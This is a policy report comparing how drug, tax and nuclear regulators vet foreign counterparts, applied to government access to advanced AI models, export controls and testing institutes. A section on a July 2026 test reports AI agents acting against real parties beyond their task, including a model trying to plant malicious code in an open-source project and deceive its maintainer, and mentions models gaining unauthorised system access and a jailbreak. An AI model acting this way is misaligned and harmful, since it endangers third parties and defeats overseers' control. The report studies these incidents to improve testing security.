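Digital Health's *Covid-19 medicine and vaccine info leaked following cyberattack* (2021) reported that EMA confirmed in December 2020 that it had suffered a cyberattack. EMA was evaluating the first COVID-19 vaccines at the time. In an early update, it said that the intruders had accessed a limited number of documents belonging to third parties, and that it was informing the companies concerned. Security Affairs' *EMA* quoted a statement from Pfizer and BioNTech that some of the documents came from their vaccine application.

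As its investigation continued, EMA found that the breach involved only one IT application and that the intruders had mainly wanted data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. In January 2021, EMA announced that some of the stolen documents had appeared online.

The attack is a useful test of FDA's procedure, although FDA wrote its guide two years later. With notice within a day, FDA would have known that something was wrong, but not how far the damage extended. It would first have asked whether the affected application held any of its files. EMA notified companies, as FDA's procedure would require, and kept contacting others as it identified more documents.

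The recovery step would have achieved very little. A letter asking the recipient to return or destroy a file may work if an official emailed it to the wrong person. It won't work on a thief, and once a document is on the internet, nobody can identify everyone who has a copy. The sender can only help the owner limit the damage and assume that competitors have read it.

The hardest decision would have been whether to stop sharing. No regulator seems to have announced suspending exchanges with EMA. A complete halt would have been hard to justify during a pandemic, when regulators needed to warn each other quickly about side effects. EMA also reported that its evaluations were still on schedule. A better response would have been to keep trade secrets off EMA's systems until EMA knew the extent of the breach, and to send safety warnings through another channel. FDA's guide allows for a partial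 halt like this but doesn't describe one.

### The theft of Bulgarian tax data

On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media received a large amount of data that a hacker had taken from the country's tax authority, the National Revenue Agency. Some of it had come from other governments through the automatic exchange of bank account information, according to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, hosts the Global Forum, which oversees these exchanges.

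Counts of the victims vary. Tax Notes reported the agency's estimate of about 4 million Bulgarian citizens and 1.1 million people who had died. *Key Takeaways from the Most Significant GDPR Personal Data Breaches* (Zahariev, Gindev and colleagues, 2025) gives a later figure of 4,104,786 "active" Bulgarian and foreign citizens. *GDPR Enforcement in Bulgaria* (2025), by the law firm CMS, puts the total at 6,074,140, which probably includes people who had died. Even the lowest figure would be more than half of Bulgaria's population of about 7 million.

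The Global Forum suspended exchanges as soon as it learned of the breach and sent data security experts to Bulgaria. Other governments would not have to send data to Bulgaria again until the experts had completed a satisfactory review and Bulgaria had fixed the problems they found. This is a clearer test for resuming exchanges than FDA's guide gives. Relying on the Forum's experts also spared each government from sending its own inspectors.

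Governments still had to act individually. Switzerland's cabinet formally suspended its transfers on 20 September, more than two months after the breach, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends AEOI with Bulgaria* (2019). The delay probably did no harm, because Switzerland sends the data once a year and had not yet sent that year's batch. A drug regulator that shares files every week could not safely wait for its cabinet. Bulgarian National Radio's *National Revenue Agency did not take enough measures* reported that Germany and Singapore had also temporarily suspended part of their exchanges.

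Bulgaria kept sending data to Switzerland but received none in return. By December 2019 it was in the same position with the tax reports of multinational companies, according to Diacron Group's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020). A one-way suspension makes sense because the breach had made it risky to store data in Bulgaria without making Bulgarian data less useful to others.

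The exact date Bulgaria began receiving data again is unclear. It was probably receiving data by 2022, when an OECD review found that its partners had no concerns about how it received their information. HMRC's *Reportable Information* also lists Bulgaria among the countries whose residents' accounts British banks must report for 2022. The suspension lasted at least five months and may have lasted much longer.

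FDA's procedure would have worked better here in some ways than in the attack on EMA. Sharing would have been easy to stop because there was only one yearly transfer to cancel. But the data could not be recovered once it had reached newsrooms and the internet. Notifying the owners was also a much bigger task because they were millions of individuals rather than a few companies. The Bulgarian agency worked with foreign tax authorities to notify the people affected.

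### Would vetting have predicted these breaches?

Bulgaria had already been vetted, but this did not prevent the breach. A country must meet the OECD's security requirements before it receives any data. Bulgaria first exchanged account data with Switzerland in 2018, and the theft occurred within about a year and a half of that exchange.

Later findings help explain why vetting can miss such a weakness. Bulgaria's data protection regulator ordered the tax agency to take 20 measures, including replacing outdated operating systems, restricting access to databases and encrypting archived data. Zahariev and colleagues report that technical experts in some of the later lawsuits found that the agency had adequate security rules but had not put them into practice effectively. An assessor who read only the rules would probably have been satisfied, but would have had a better chance of finding the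 problem by asking for the date of the last system upgrade or trying to get into the database with an ordinary employee's account.

Hindsight can make the warning signs look clearer than they were, though. Even after years of litigation, nobody had established exactly which precautions the agency had neglected. A court cancelled some of the 20 measures, partly because it found that the agency already kept logs and regularly analysed its risks. A higher court partly overturned that decision, and there was no final ruling as of early 2025. The regulator also fined the agency 5.1 million leva (about €2.6 million), but that case ended because the time limit had expired.

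The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a successful attack does not in itself prove that an organisation's security was inadequate, but that an organisation facing a claim for damages must prove its security was appropriate. A sender could apply the same rule to counterparts that have been breached. It would not fail them automatically, since even a good agency can be breached, but it would ask for evidence that their security was appropriate before sending another sensitive file.

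EMA is a harder case to judge. In 2017, FDA certified that EMA had demonstrated its ability to protect trade secrets, and intruders got in about three years later. The certification may have been correct when FDA made it. The breach involved one IT application, but that doesn't show whether an assessor could have spotted the weakness in advance. The threat was easy to foresee, though, because vaccine applications were probably the most sought-after files any drug regulator held in late 2020. EMA's partners could have asked how it was protecting them.

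Vetting can still be useful despite these two breaches. Suppose 90 of a sender's 100 counterpart agencies pass a security test and each has a 2% yearly chance of a breach, while the ten that fail each have a 10% chance. The sender should expect 1.8 breaches a year among the agencies that passed and one among those that failed. Most breaches would happen at agencies that had passed, even though the test correctly identified the agencies with five times the risk. Vetting helps a sender decide whom to trust with a file, but the sender still needs a plan for a breach at an agency that passed.

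### When to reassess

The NRC's five-year interval is probably long enough for counterparts that receive only routine technical information. For those that hold trade secrets or details of a plant's security, a short yearly questionnaire and a full reassessment every two or three years would be more suitable. Bulgaria's case suggests adding a check during the first year of sharing, when an assessor can see how the counterpart handles real files. The OECD also reassesses countries after they start receiving data.

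Some events should lead to a reassessment straight away. Changes to a counterpart's law, leadership, computer systems or contractors are the obvious ones, along with any breach. The sender should also watch for changes that have nothing to do with the counterpart's own conduct:

- The information becomes much more valuable, as vaccine files did during the pandemic.
- Another agency suffers a breach through software or a contractor that the counterpart also uses.
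- The sender plans to give the same file to several more recipients.
- Relations between the two governments break down. Switzerland suspended its exchange with Russia in September 2022 because of the attack on Ukraine.

A reassessment need not stop all cooperation. The sender can continue to send safety warnings but hold back its most sensitive files until the counterpart has answered a few questions. After a serious breach, the sender should check the counterpart before resuming sharing and again about a year later, when attention to the breach has faded.

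Stopping future transfers does not protect files the counterpart already has. Bulgaria's partners could withhold the next year's data but not take back what they had already sent. So at each reassessment, the sender should review the list of files it has shared and ask the counterpart to delete those it no longer needs.

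## Who decides which governments get AI models

A government that wants to examine an advanced AI model usually has to ask a private company, and the company's home government may object. By contrast, a drug regulator that wants to send an inspection report abroad already has the report and can send it when its own country's law allows. Model access means any permission to use or inspect a model, from typing questions into a filtered version to holding its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. American companies lead the field, so during 2026 many decisions about access ended up with the US government.

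### Licences for foreigners

The American developer Anthropic first shared its Mythos model in April 2026, with a limited group of companies and institutions. It warned that Mythos was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release widely. In early June it expanded the scheme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. The White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The carrier's revenue from China in 2024 was only about $1.9 million.

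In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. But a source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked access without being threatened.

Anthropic then released Fable 5, a public version of the model that would not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have Mythos or Fable. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees and, as Axios' *Scoop* reported, foreign governments.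 Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody.

An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had got around the model's safeguards. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the US government strengthened the defences of its national security agencies. Anthropic said the evidence showed only a narrow weakness. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, the technique involved asking the model to read code and point out flaws, which Anthropic said rival models could also do.

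Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a congressional committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), carries out such assessments. In the same testimony, reported by S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said no such review was required.

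### Britain asks for an exemption

Britain and the EU both lobbied for exemptions, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). Downing Street pressed the White House for several days, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G7 summit. The evidence that Washington refused is thinner, because The Next Web and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* both relied on an unnamed source who told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain.

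City AM also reported that American officials expected any relaxation to apply globally, and that they had originally aimed to make Anthropic withdraw the models while they assessed them. If so, Britain could not have won an exemption by showing that its officials were trustworthy, because the American officials were worried about the models themselves.

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" in addressing the risks and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government, although officials had told the company that they would lift the restrictions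 once it had addressed their security concerns. They lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The end of the controls removed Washington's objection, but no government could get Mythos unless Anthropic agreed. On 1 July, a European Commission spokesman said the EU was looking forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about joining Project Glasswing.

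### Testing by the UK institute

An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain founded the first well-known one in 2023, and developers have voluntarily let it test many of their models before release.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Officials wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models. One official told Politico that the White House was doing this "because they're American companies" and had applied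 the same policy to every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The company said only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to reach international partners as soon as possible. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described the episode as the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

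News of the reversal also came through the press, when The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Reuters reported, in a story The Straits Times ran as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), that neither the president's representatives nor the two companies had yet responded to requests for comment. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), published on 17 November, treated the restoration as settled and put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute had already gone without Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the interruption was probably longer.

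### Executive Order 14409

The president had signed an order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to set up a process with several steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
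3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners.

The order requires "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" when the US government receives a model, and calls for limits on use and disclosure. A careful drug regulator would ask for much the same from a foreign counterpart, but these conditions cover only the US government's own access. They are worth having because federal systems will hold sensitive details about several companies' models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this could make those systems a target.

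The order does not mention foreign governments or define a trusted partner. It says only that early access should promote secure innovation and help protect critical infrastructure, which suggests its drafters mainly had in mind companies such as banks and utilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody can properly assess eligibility without criteria. It recommends that the government's standards institute publish criteria based on what each partner does. It also recommends that outside research centres check the NSA's work, because the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it.

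Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. On 13 October, two days after the report that Britain had regained access, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

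The order can be read in at least two ways. If a foreign institute counts as a trusted partner, a developer in the scheme might have to make it wait up to 30 days while the American agencies go first. That would fit what the official told Politico in September. If trusted partners are only companies that run or defend important systems, the order doesn't cover foreign institutes, and the September request was a separate decision. The October reversal fits the second reading better, but it could also have been an exception for Britain. A government that wants access can't tell whether it has to meet any conditions, or which ones.

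By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is licensing in practice, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June, for example, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler's testimony to Congress supports this argument. According to S&P Global, he said that his bureau could restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignored the order's procedure, and that developers now knew this. The think tank, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it wants Congress to require disclosure and allow courts to review such decisions.

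### Who can refuse

A foreign government generally needs both the developer and the developer's home government to agree, and either can refuse.

A developer can refuse to share a model with most governments because they have no legal power to compel it. Britain would need new legislation to make developers give its AI institute access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain. The EU's AI Act does let the European Commission demand access to evaluate some general-purpose models. But that power applies to models on the EU market, so it is of little use for a model that a developer has released only to selected American organisations.

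The home government can refuse formally, by requiring a licence, or informally, by asking the developer to hold back. An informal request is easier to make and harder to challenge in court, since there may be no document to contest. The legal basis for a formal refusal is also uncertain. Export experts told Reuters that the Commerce Department might lack the authority to impose the June restrictions, because foreigners use these models remotely and nobody physically exports anything. Anthropic objected to the restrictions but complied within hours.

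Imposing a restriction can also be easier than obtaining an exception to it. The Commerce Department issued the June letter without the formal agreement of other departments, but the State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications for export licences. A foreign government seeking a licence might therefore have had to satisfy four departments.

In June, the owner of the technology wanted to share it, but its government obstructed this. By contrast, when a regulator sends a file it already holds, the owner of a trade secret may not want it to go abroad. Rules written to protect that owner from a careless regulator do not help much when the obstacle is the owner's own government.

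Ending model access is also easier than recovering a file. Anthropic could cut off SK Telecom at once, whereas FDA can only ask a foreign regulator to return or destroy a report. Access through a developer's own computers is therefore safer for the developer, though the recipient keeps whatever it has already learned, including any vulnerabilities the model found. Weights are more like a file, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer, who cannot switch it off.

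Access to a remote model is easy to withdraw, which is a disadvantage for the recipient. A hospital or ministry that relies on the model can lose it overnight, as British users of Fable 5 did, whereas a regulator that has read a foreign inspection report can still act on it if relations worsen.

### The security case and the allies' objections

The administration's best argument is that the main danger is misuse of the model, not a leak. If a foreign bank supervisor mishandles an examination report, the harm falls mostly on the bank. But an attacker who has access to a model that can find software flaws, and a way around its safeguards, might break into thousands of systems without a leak. In that case, it would make sense to stop the spread of the model first and examine individual recipients later.

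Early access to a model is also an advantage. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, by the former Defense Department official Matthew Ferren for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the White House saw a limited period in which American companies and agencies could fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar models. Officials were alarmed by reports that unauthorised parties had gained access to restricted models and that users could sometimes get past the safeguards on public ones. Sharing a restricted model with more recipients makes unauthorised access more likely.

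Ferren nevertheless thinks the restrictions were a mistake, because defenders need these tools too. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. They said Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance over rivals, including Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model that anyone could use. Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind America's. The June controls lasted 18 days, roughly 7% to 20% of that lead, and most defenders could not use the two models at all during that time.

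Allied governments objected mainly to depending on decisions they could not influence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He also compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, because important systems relied on a single provider. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the restrictions showed why Britain needed more AI capability of its own. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help shape the controls, so that countries would apply similar standards instead of having them imposed.

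In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) fears that foreign customers will look for alternatives to American technology, as they did after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013. Kerry was acting commerce secretary that year. Some 46 countries are already putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own. If enough of these succeed, Washington will have less control over who uses advanced AI than it had before.

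The security case is stronger for the June decision than for the September one. In June, officials believed that a model on general release had a dangerous flaw. In September, they were delaying a specialist government body that looks for such flaws before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. A wait of a few days might be reasonable if American agencies were urgently patching a serious flaw, but the reported request had no fixed end date and lasted until those agencies had finished. Delaying British testers also does little to stop attackers from using a model once its developer has released it publicly.

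### Did the recipient's ability to protect information matter?

The public record contains no decision in which American officials cited a foreign government's secrecy law, security practice or independence.

| Decision in 2026 | Ground that officials gave | Did they cite the recipient's ability to protect information? |
|---|---|---|
| Early June: SK Telecom loses Mythos | Alleged ties to China | Not directly, though they objected to who might influence it |
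| 12 June: foreigners need a licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | A reported jailbreak, and American systems that were not ready | No, the rule covered every foreigner |
| 26 June: some partners regain Mythos 5 | Anthropic's progress in addressing the risks | Unclear, because nobody has published what "trusted" means |
| 30 June: the Commerce Department lifts the controls | Officials had promised this once Anthropic met their security concerns | No |
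| September: American agencies test before Britain | The developers are American, and American systems should be secure first | No |
| October: Washington reportedly drops that request | None reported | No |

The SK Telecom case comes closest. Checking a recipient for ties to a hostile government resembles the independence test, because both concern who could pressure the recipient. But SK Telecom is a company rather than a regulator, and the reports describe its alleged connections without mentioning how it stored information or who could use its account.

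Officials may have examined such things privately, especially when they chose the trusted partners. Even if they did, governments that want access have no way to learn from the results. After its data breach, Bulgaria's tax agency knew it had to fix the problems the OECD's experts found. Britain had no comparable findings to act on in June or September. Doubling its institute's security budget would not have removed either of the grounds that officials gave.

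### The EU's rule and the institutes' network

Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a legal standard for sharing confidential information about AI with foreign governments. The European Commission and EU member states may exchange such information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but they must first have an arrangement with the country that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality. The exchange must also comply with international and trade agreements.

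"Adequate" sounds less demanding than the equivalence that EU banking law requires. The article does not require demonstrated ability, unlike the American drug statute, so a country could perhaps qualify based on its laws and promises. The article also does not specify how to judge adequacy, who should judge it, or whether anyone must publish the result. The Commission's decisions on foreign audit regulators show one way to settle these questions.

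The article applies only to information that European authorities already hold, such as a developer's technical documents, so it works much like the rules for drug and bank regulators. It would help decide whether Brussels could send Anthropic's documents to another country, but it would not oblige Anthropic to let that country use Mythos. The recipient must also be a regulatory authority. The UK AI Security Institute might not qualify, however well it protected the documents, because it is a research body with no power to regulate developers.

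The institutes also have an international network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. It appears to have no secrecy or security requirements for joining. Its founding mission statement describes how members will cooperate on subjects such as research and testing, but sets no such requirements.

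Admitting institutes without a strict security test was reasonable for a network that mostly compares testing methods, because such a test would have kept out new institutes that had few secrets to protect. The lack of a test would be a problem if the network began handling unreleased models. Kerry wants the United States to review leading-edge models with its partners through the network. A developer asked to take part would need separate evidence of each institute's security, because membership does not provide any.

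## Applying the tests to governments that want AI access

A developer or government judging whether a foreign government could protect an advanced AI model could borrow the tests that drug, bank and nuclear regulators use. It would first need to know what the foreign government was asking for, because "access" can mean anything from a summary of test results to a complete copy of the model.

### Five levels of access

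| What the government gets | Tests that matter most | What the sender can undo after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Test results:** the developer's findings about what the model can do and where its safeguards fail | Law, especially public-access rules and limits on use | It can fix a faulty safeguard, but it can't recover the document |
| **Filtered queries:** questions to a model with its normal safeguards on | Independence, because others may want to use the account | It can close the account, but the user keeps the answers |
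| **Queries with safeguards off** | Security practice, then independence | It can cut off access, but it can't reverse what anyone has done with the model |
| **An unreleased model:** queries before the public launch | Law, security practice and independence | It can close the account, and much of the secret loses its value at launch |
| **The weights** | All three, with security the hardest to pass | Nothing |

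Of the kinds of AI access a government might want, access to test results is the most like holding a regulator's file. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that full internal reports may contain hazardous details, such as information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. They suggest redacting whatever is not essential to the results and giving the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security. The two kinds of detail deserve different treatment because a developer can repair a safeguard after its weakness is revealed, but cannot undo the release of a dangerous biological method.

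A government that uses the same filtered service as paying customers gets little that those customers don't, so a long assessment would waste time. Filtered answers can still be sensitive, though. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of models from four American developers. The testers used straightforward questions and got every model to produce information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category.

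Answers can also help a competitor copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's output. American security agencies say that China-based AI companies are doing this to leading US models (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). A government account with no usage limit could therefore leak more than shared documents would. The developer can reduce that risk by capping the number of questions and looking for suspicious patterns.

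Turning the safeguards off changes who might want the account. Charnock and colleagues class this kind of access as "black-box" because the tester sees the model's answers but not its internal workings. That label is useful for describing how much a tester can learn about the model, but it is a poor guide to misuse. They acknowledge that a malicious tester could use a model without refusals to help with a cyberattack. A country's intelligence service might also want to borrow the account, so the developer has to ask whether the testing body could refuse such a request.

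Confidential information about an unreleased model includes what the model can do and when the company will launch it. Testers want as much time as they can get because longer tests find more problems, though they also give an intruder more time. The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Staff who test models from several companies may also carry know-how from one to another without copying a document, so a duty of professional secrecy should cover what they remember.

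The levels are not in strict order of risk, since an unreleased model with safeguards may be less dangerous than a released one without them. A government that asks for an unreleased model without safeguards has to meet the requirements both for unreleased models and for models without safeguards.

A recipient of a model's weights can run the model without the developer. It can also remove the model's restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor, as Just Security explains.

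Many governments that ask for a model's weights could do their work with less access. A developer can give testers a programming interface that lets them examine some of what happens inside the model while the weights stay on the developer's own servers. This is like letting a regulator read a file in the sender's office. A skilled tester may still be able to reconstruct parts of the model from what they see through the interface, so the developer has to record what testers do and close their accounts when they finish.

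### When a British test went wrong

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published unusually detailed evidence about its own security practice because one of its tests went wrong in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents try to solve a hacking challenge. They tested seven models in 122 runs. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

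In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and to deceive a human maintainer into approving it. A maintainer spotted the code and refused.

AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, although a few had limited effects. Since both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, Mythos 5 must have gone beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate applies only to an unusual test in which some runs were connected, and AISI can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

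A confidentiality assessment normally covers whether an outsider could get in and copy something. In this case the danger came from inside, and the agents did not try to break into AISI's other systems. Unlike an inspection report given to a drug regulator, a model with its safeguards off could attack third parties, so the security test must also cover whether the recipient can stop the model from doing harm.

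AISI responded well in several ways. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, reviewed every run, and contacted the affected parties. AISI published an account of the incident and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching this kind of test as it ran. Some tasks were also misconfigured, so an agent wrongly concluded that it could not succeed within the rules.

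The most worrying weakness AISI admitted was in management. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. An assessor could easily miss this kind of weakness because the policy was probably reasonable when AISI adopted it.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions, and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that staff had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and could resume most testing. Later that month, AISI (2026) rightly set out the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

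These changes address the causes that AISI identified, but the evidence for them comes mostly from AISI itself. Before a developer supplies another model with its safeguards off, it should ask to see the results of any outside review. It could also run a trial, such as instructing an agent to contact a harmless dummy website outside the permitted area, without warning the staff on duty, to see whether the new monitoring blocks the attempt.

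Other testers have had problems too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had internet access because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured, whereas AISI had granted it on purpose. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and in May they probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. It would be unfair to fail AISI for disclosing an incident while passing a tester that has published nothing. It would be better to hold every tester to the same standard, perhaps drawing on the Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

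In October, President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. A foreign testing institute is not a developer, so its agreement with the developer should also require it to report any security incident to the developer promptly, as FDA expects of its counterparts.

### How secure must weights be?

The usual scale for the security of weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 2024. It has five levels, each defined by the attackers that the security could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them:

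- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops most professional attackers who are looking for an easy target.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates or insiders.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by the institutions with the strongest hacking abilities.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

The scale is still in use, and two documents from 2026 build on it. In March, a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI developers published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements for the highest level. The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It aims for developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029 and concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare for, such as buildings and specialised hardware.

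Under the draft, the weights stay in an isolated enclave inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connection. Equipment physically limits how fast data can leave. Because weights are large, this limit gives security staff much longer to notice a theft. To steal one terabyte of weights, an intruder would need about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, nearly 12 days at a megabyte a second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes a second.

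In July, RAND extended the scale to the methods and know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out five similar levels and identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain this knowledge. It notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of it. An institute that never holds the weights might therefore still need strong protection for what its staff learn from a developer's engineers.

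The developers don't meet the highest standard either. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Security at that level should keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government.

A foreign institute at SL3 would be as secure as the developer, but a second copy of the weights would give thieves another chance to steal them. The sender should therefore decide which attackers would want the model and require security that could stop them, rather than only matching the developer's security. If a hostile state would make a serious effort to steal the model, the recipient would need at least SL4, and probably SL5.

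A state laboratory that already handles military secrets might protect weights better than the company that made them, because it has cleared staff and guarded buildings. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5, and suggest that developers may need government help. A civilian testing institute would not necessarily share the state laboratory's facilities.

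A government may also want the weights for a reason that supervised access can't satisfy. After Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, an ally could reasonably want a copy that nobody in Washington or San Francisco could disable. But a theft of that copy would be irreversible, because the developer couldn't disable it. A contract that guarantees notice before a developer withdraws a model would be much safer, although the developer couldn't keep that promise if its government ordered an immediate shutdown.

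### Five governments

The table applies the tests to five governments. A question in a cell means the sender would need an answer before giving the recipient more access, not that the recipient has failed. The tests of law, security and independence are still pass-or-fail.

| Recipient | Law | Security practice | Independence | What it could offer in return | Highest level the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
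| UK AI Security Institute | General exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act | A serious incident in July 2026, followed by three changes | Part of a ministry | Findings, testing tools and national security expertise | An unreleased model on the developer's servers |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act requires confidentiality and cybersecurity | Has an outsider tested its systems? | Part of the European Commission, which also regulates developers | One assessment on behalf of 27 countries | Filtered queries |
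| Japan's AI safety institute | Which secrecy duty covers its staff and contractors? | What sensitive models has it handled, and for how long? | Can a ministry demand its files? | Tests in Japanese | Filtered queries |
| United Arab Emirates | Which agency would receive the model, and what law binds it? | Where would it run its tests? | Could a local AI company see the results? | Tests in Arabic, and help in applying common controls | Filtered queries |
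| China | Does any secrecy law cover AI test results from abroad? | Would it let foreigners inspect its systems? | Could it refuse an intelligence service or a Chinese developer? | Test results for Chinese models | Redacted test results |

The UK's AISI has the most evidence in its favour, partly because developers have given it many models before release. The law protects the information it receives less specifically than information held by Britain's financial regulator, whose own statute makes unlawful disclosure a crime. AISI would have to rely more on general exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act. One covers information that someone provided in confidence. Another covers trade secrets and commercial interests, but it does not apply if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in withholding the information. A developer should therefore state in writing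 that it supplies its information in confidence.

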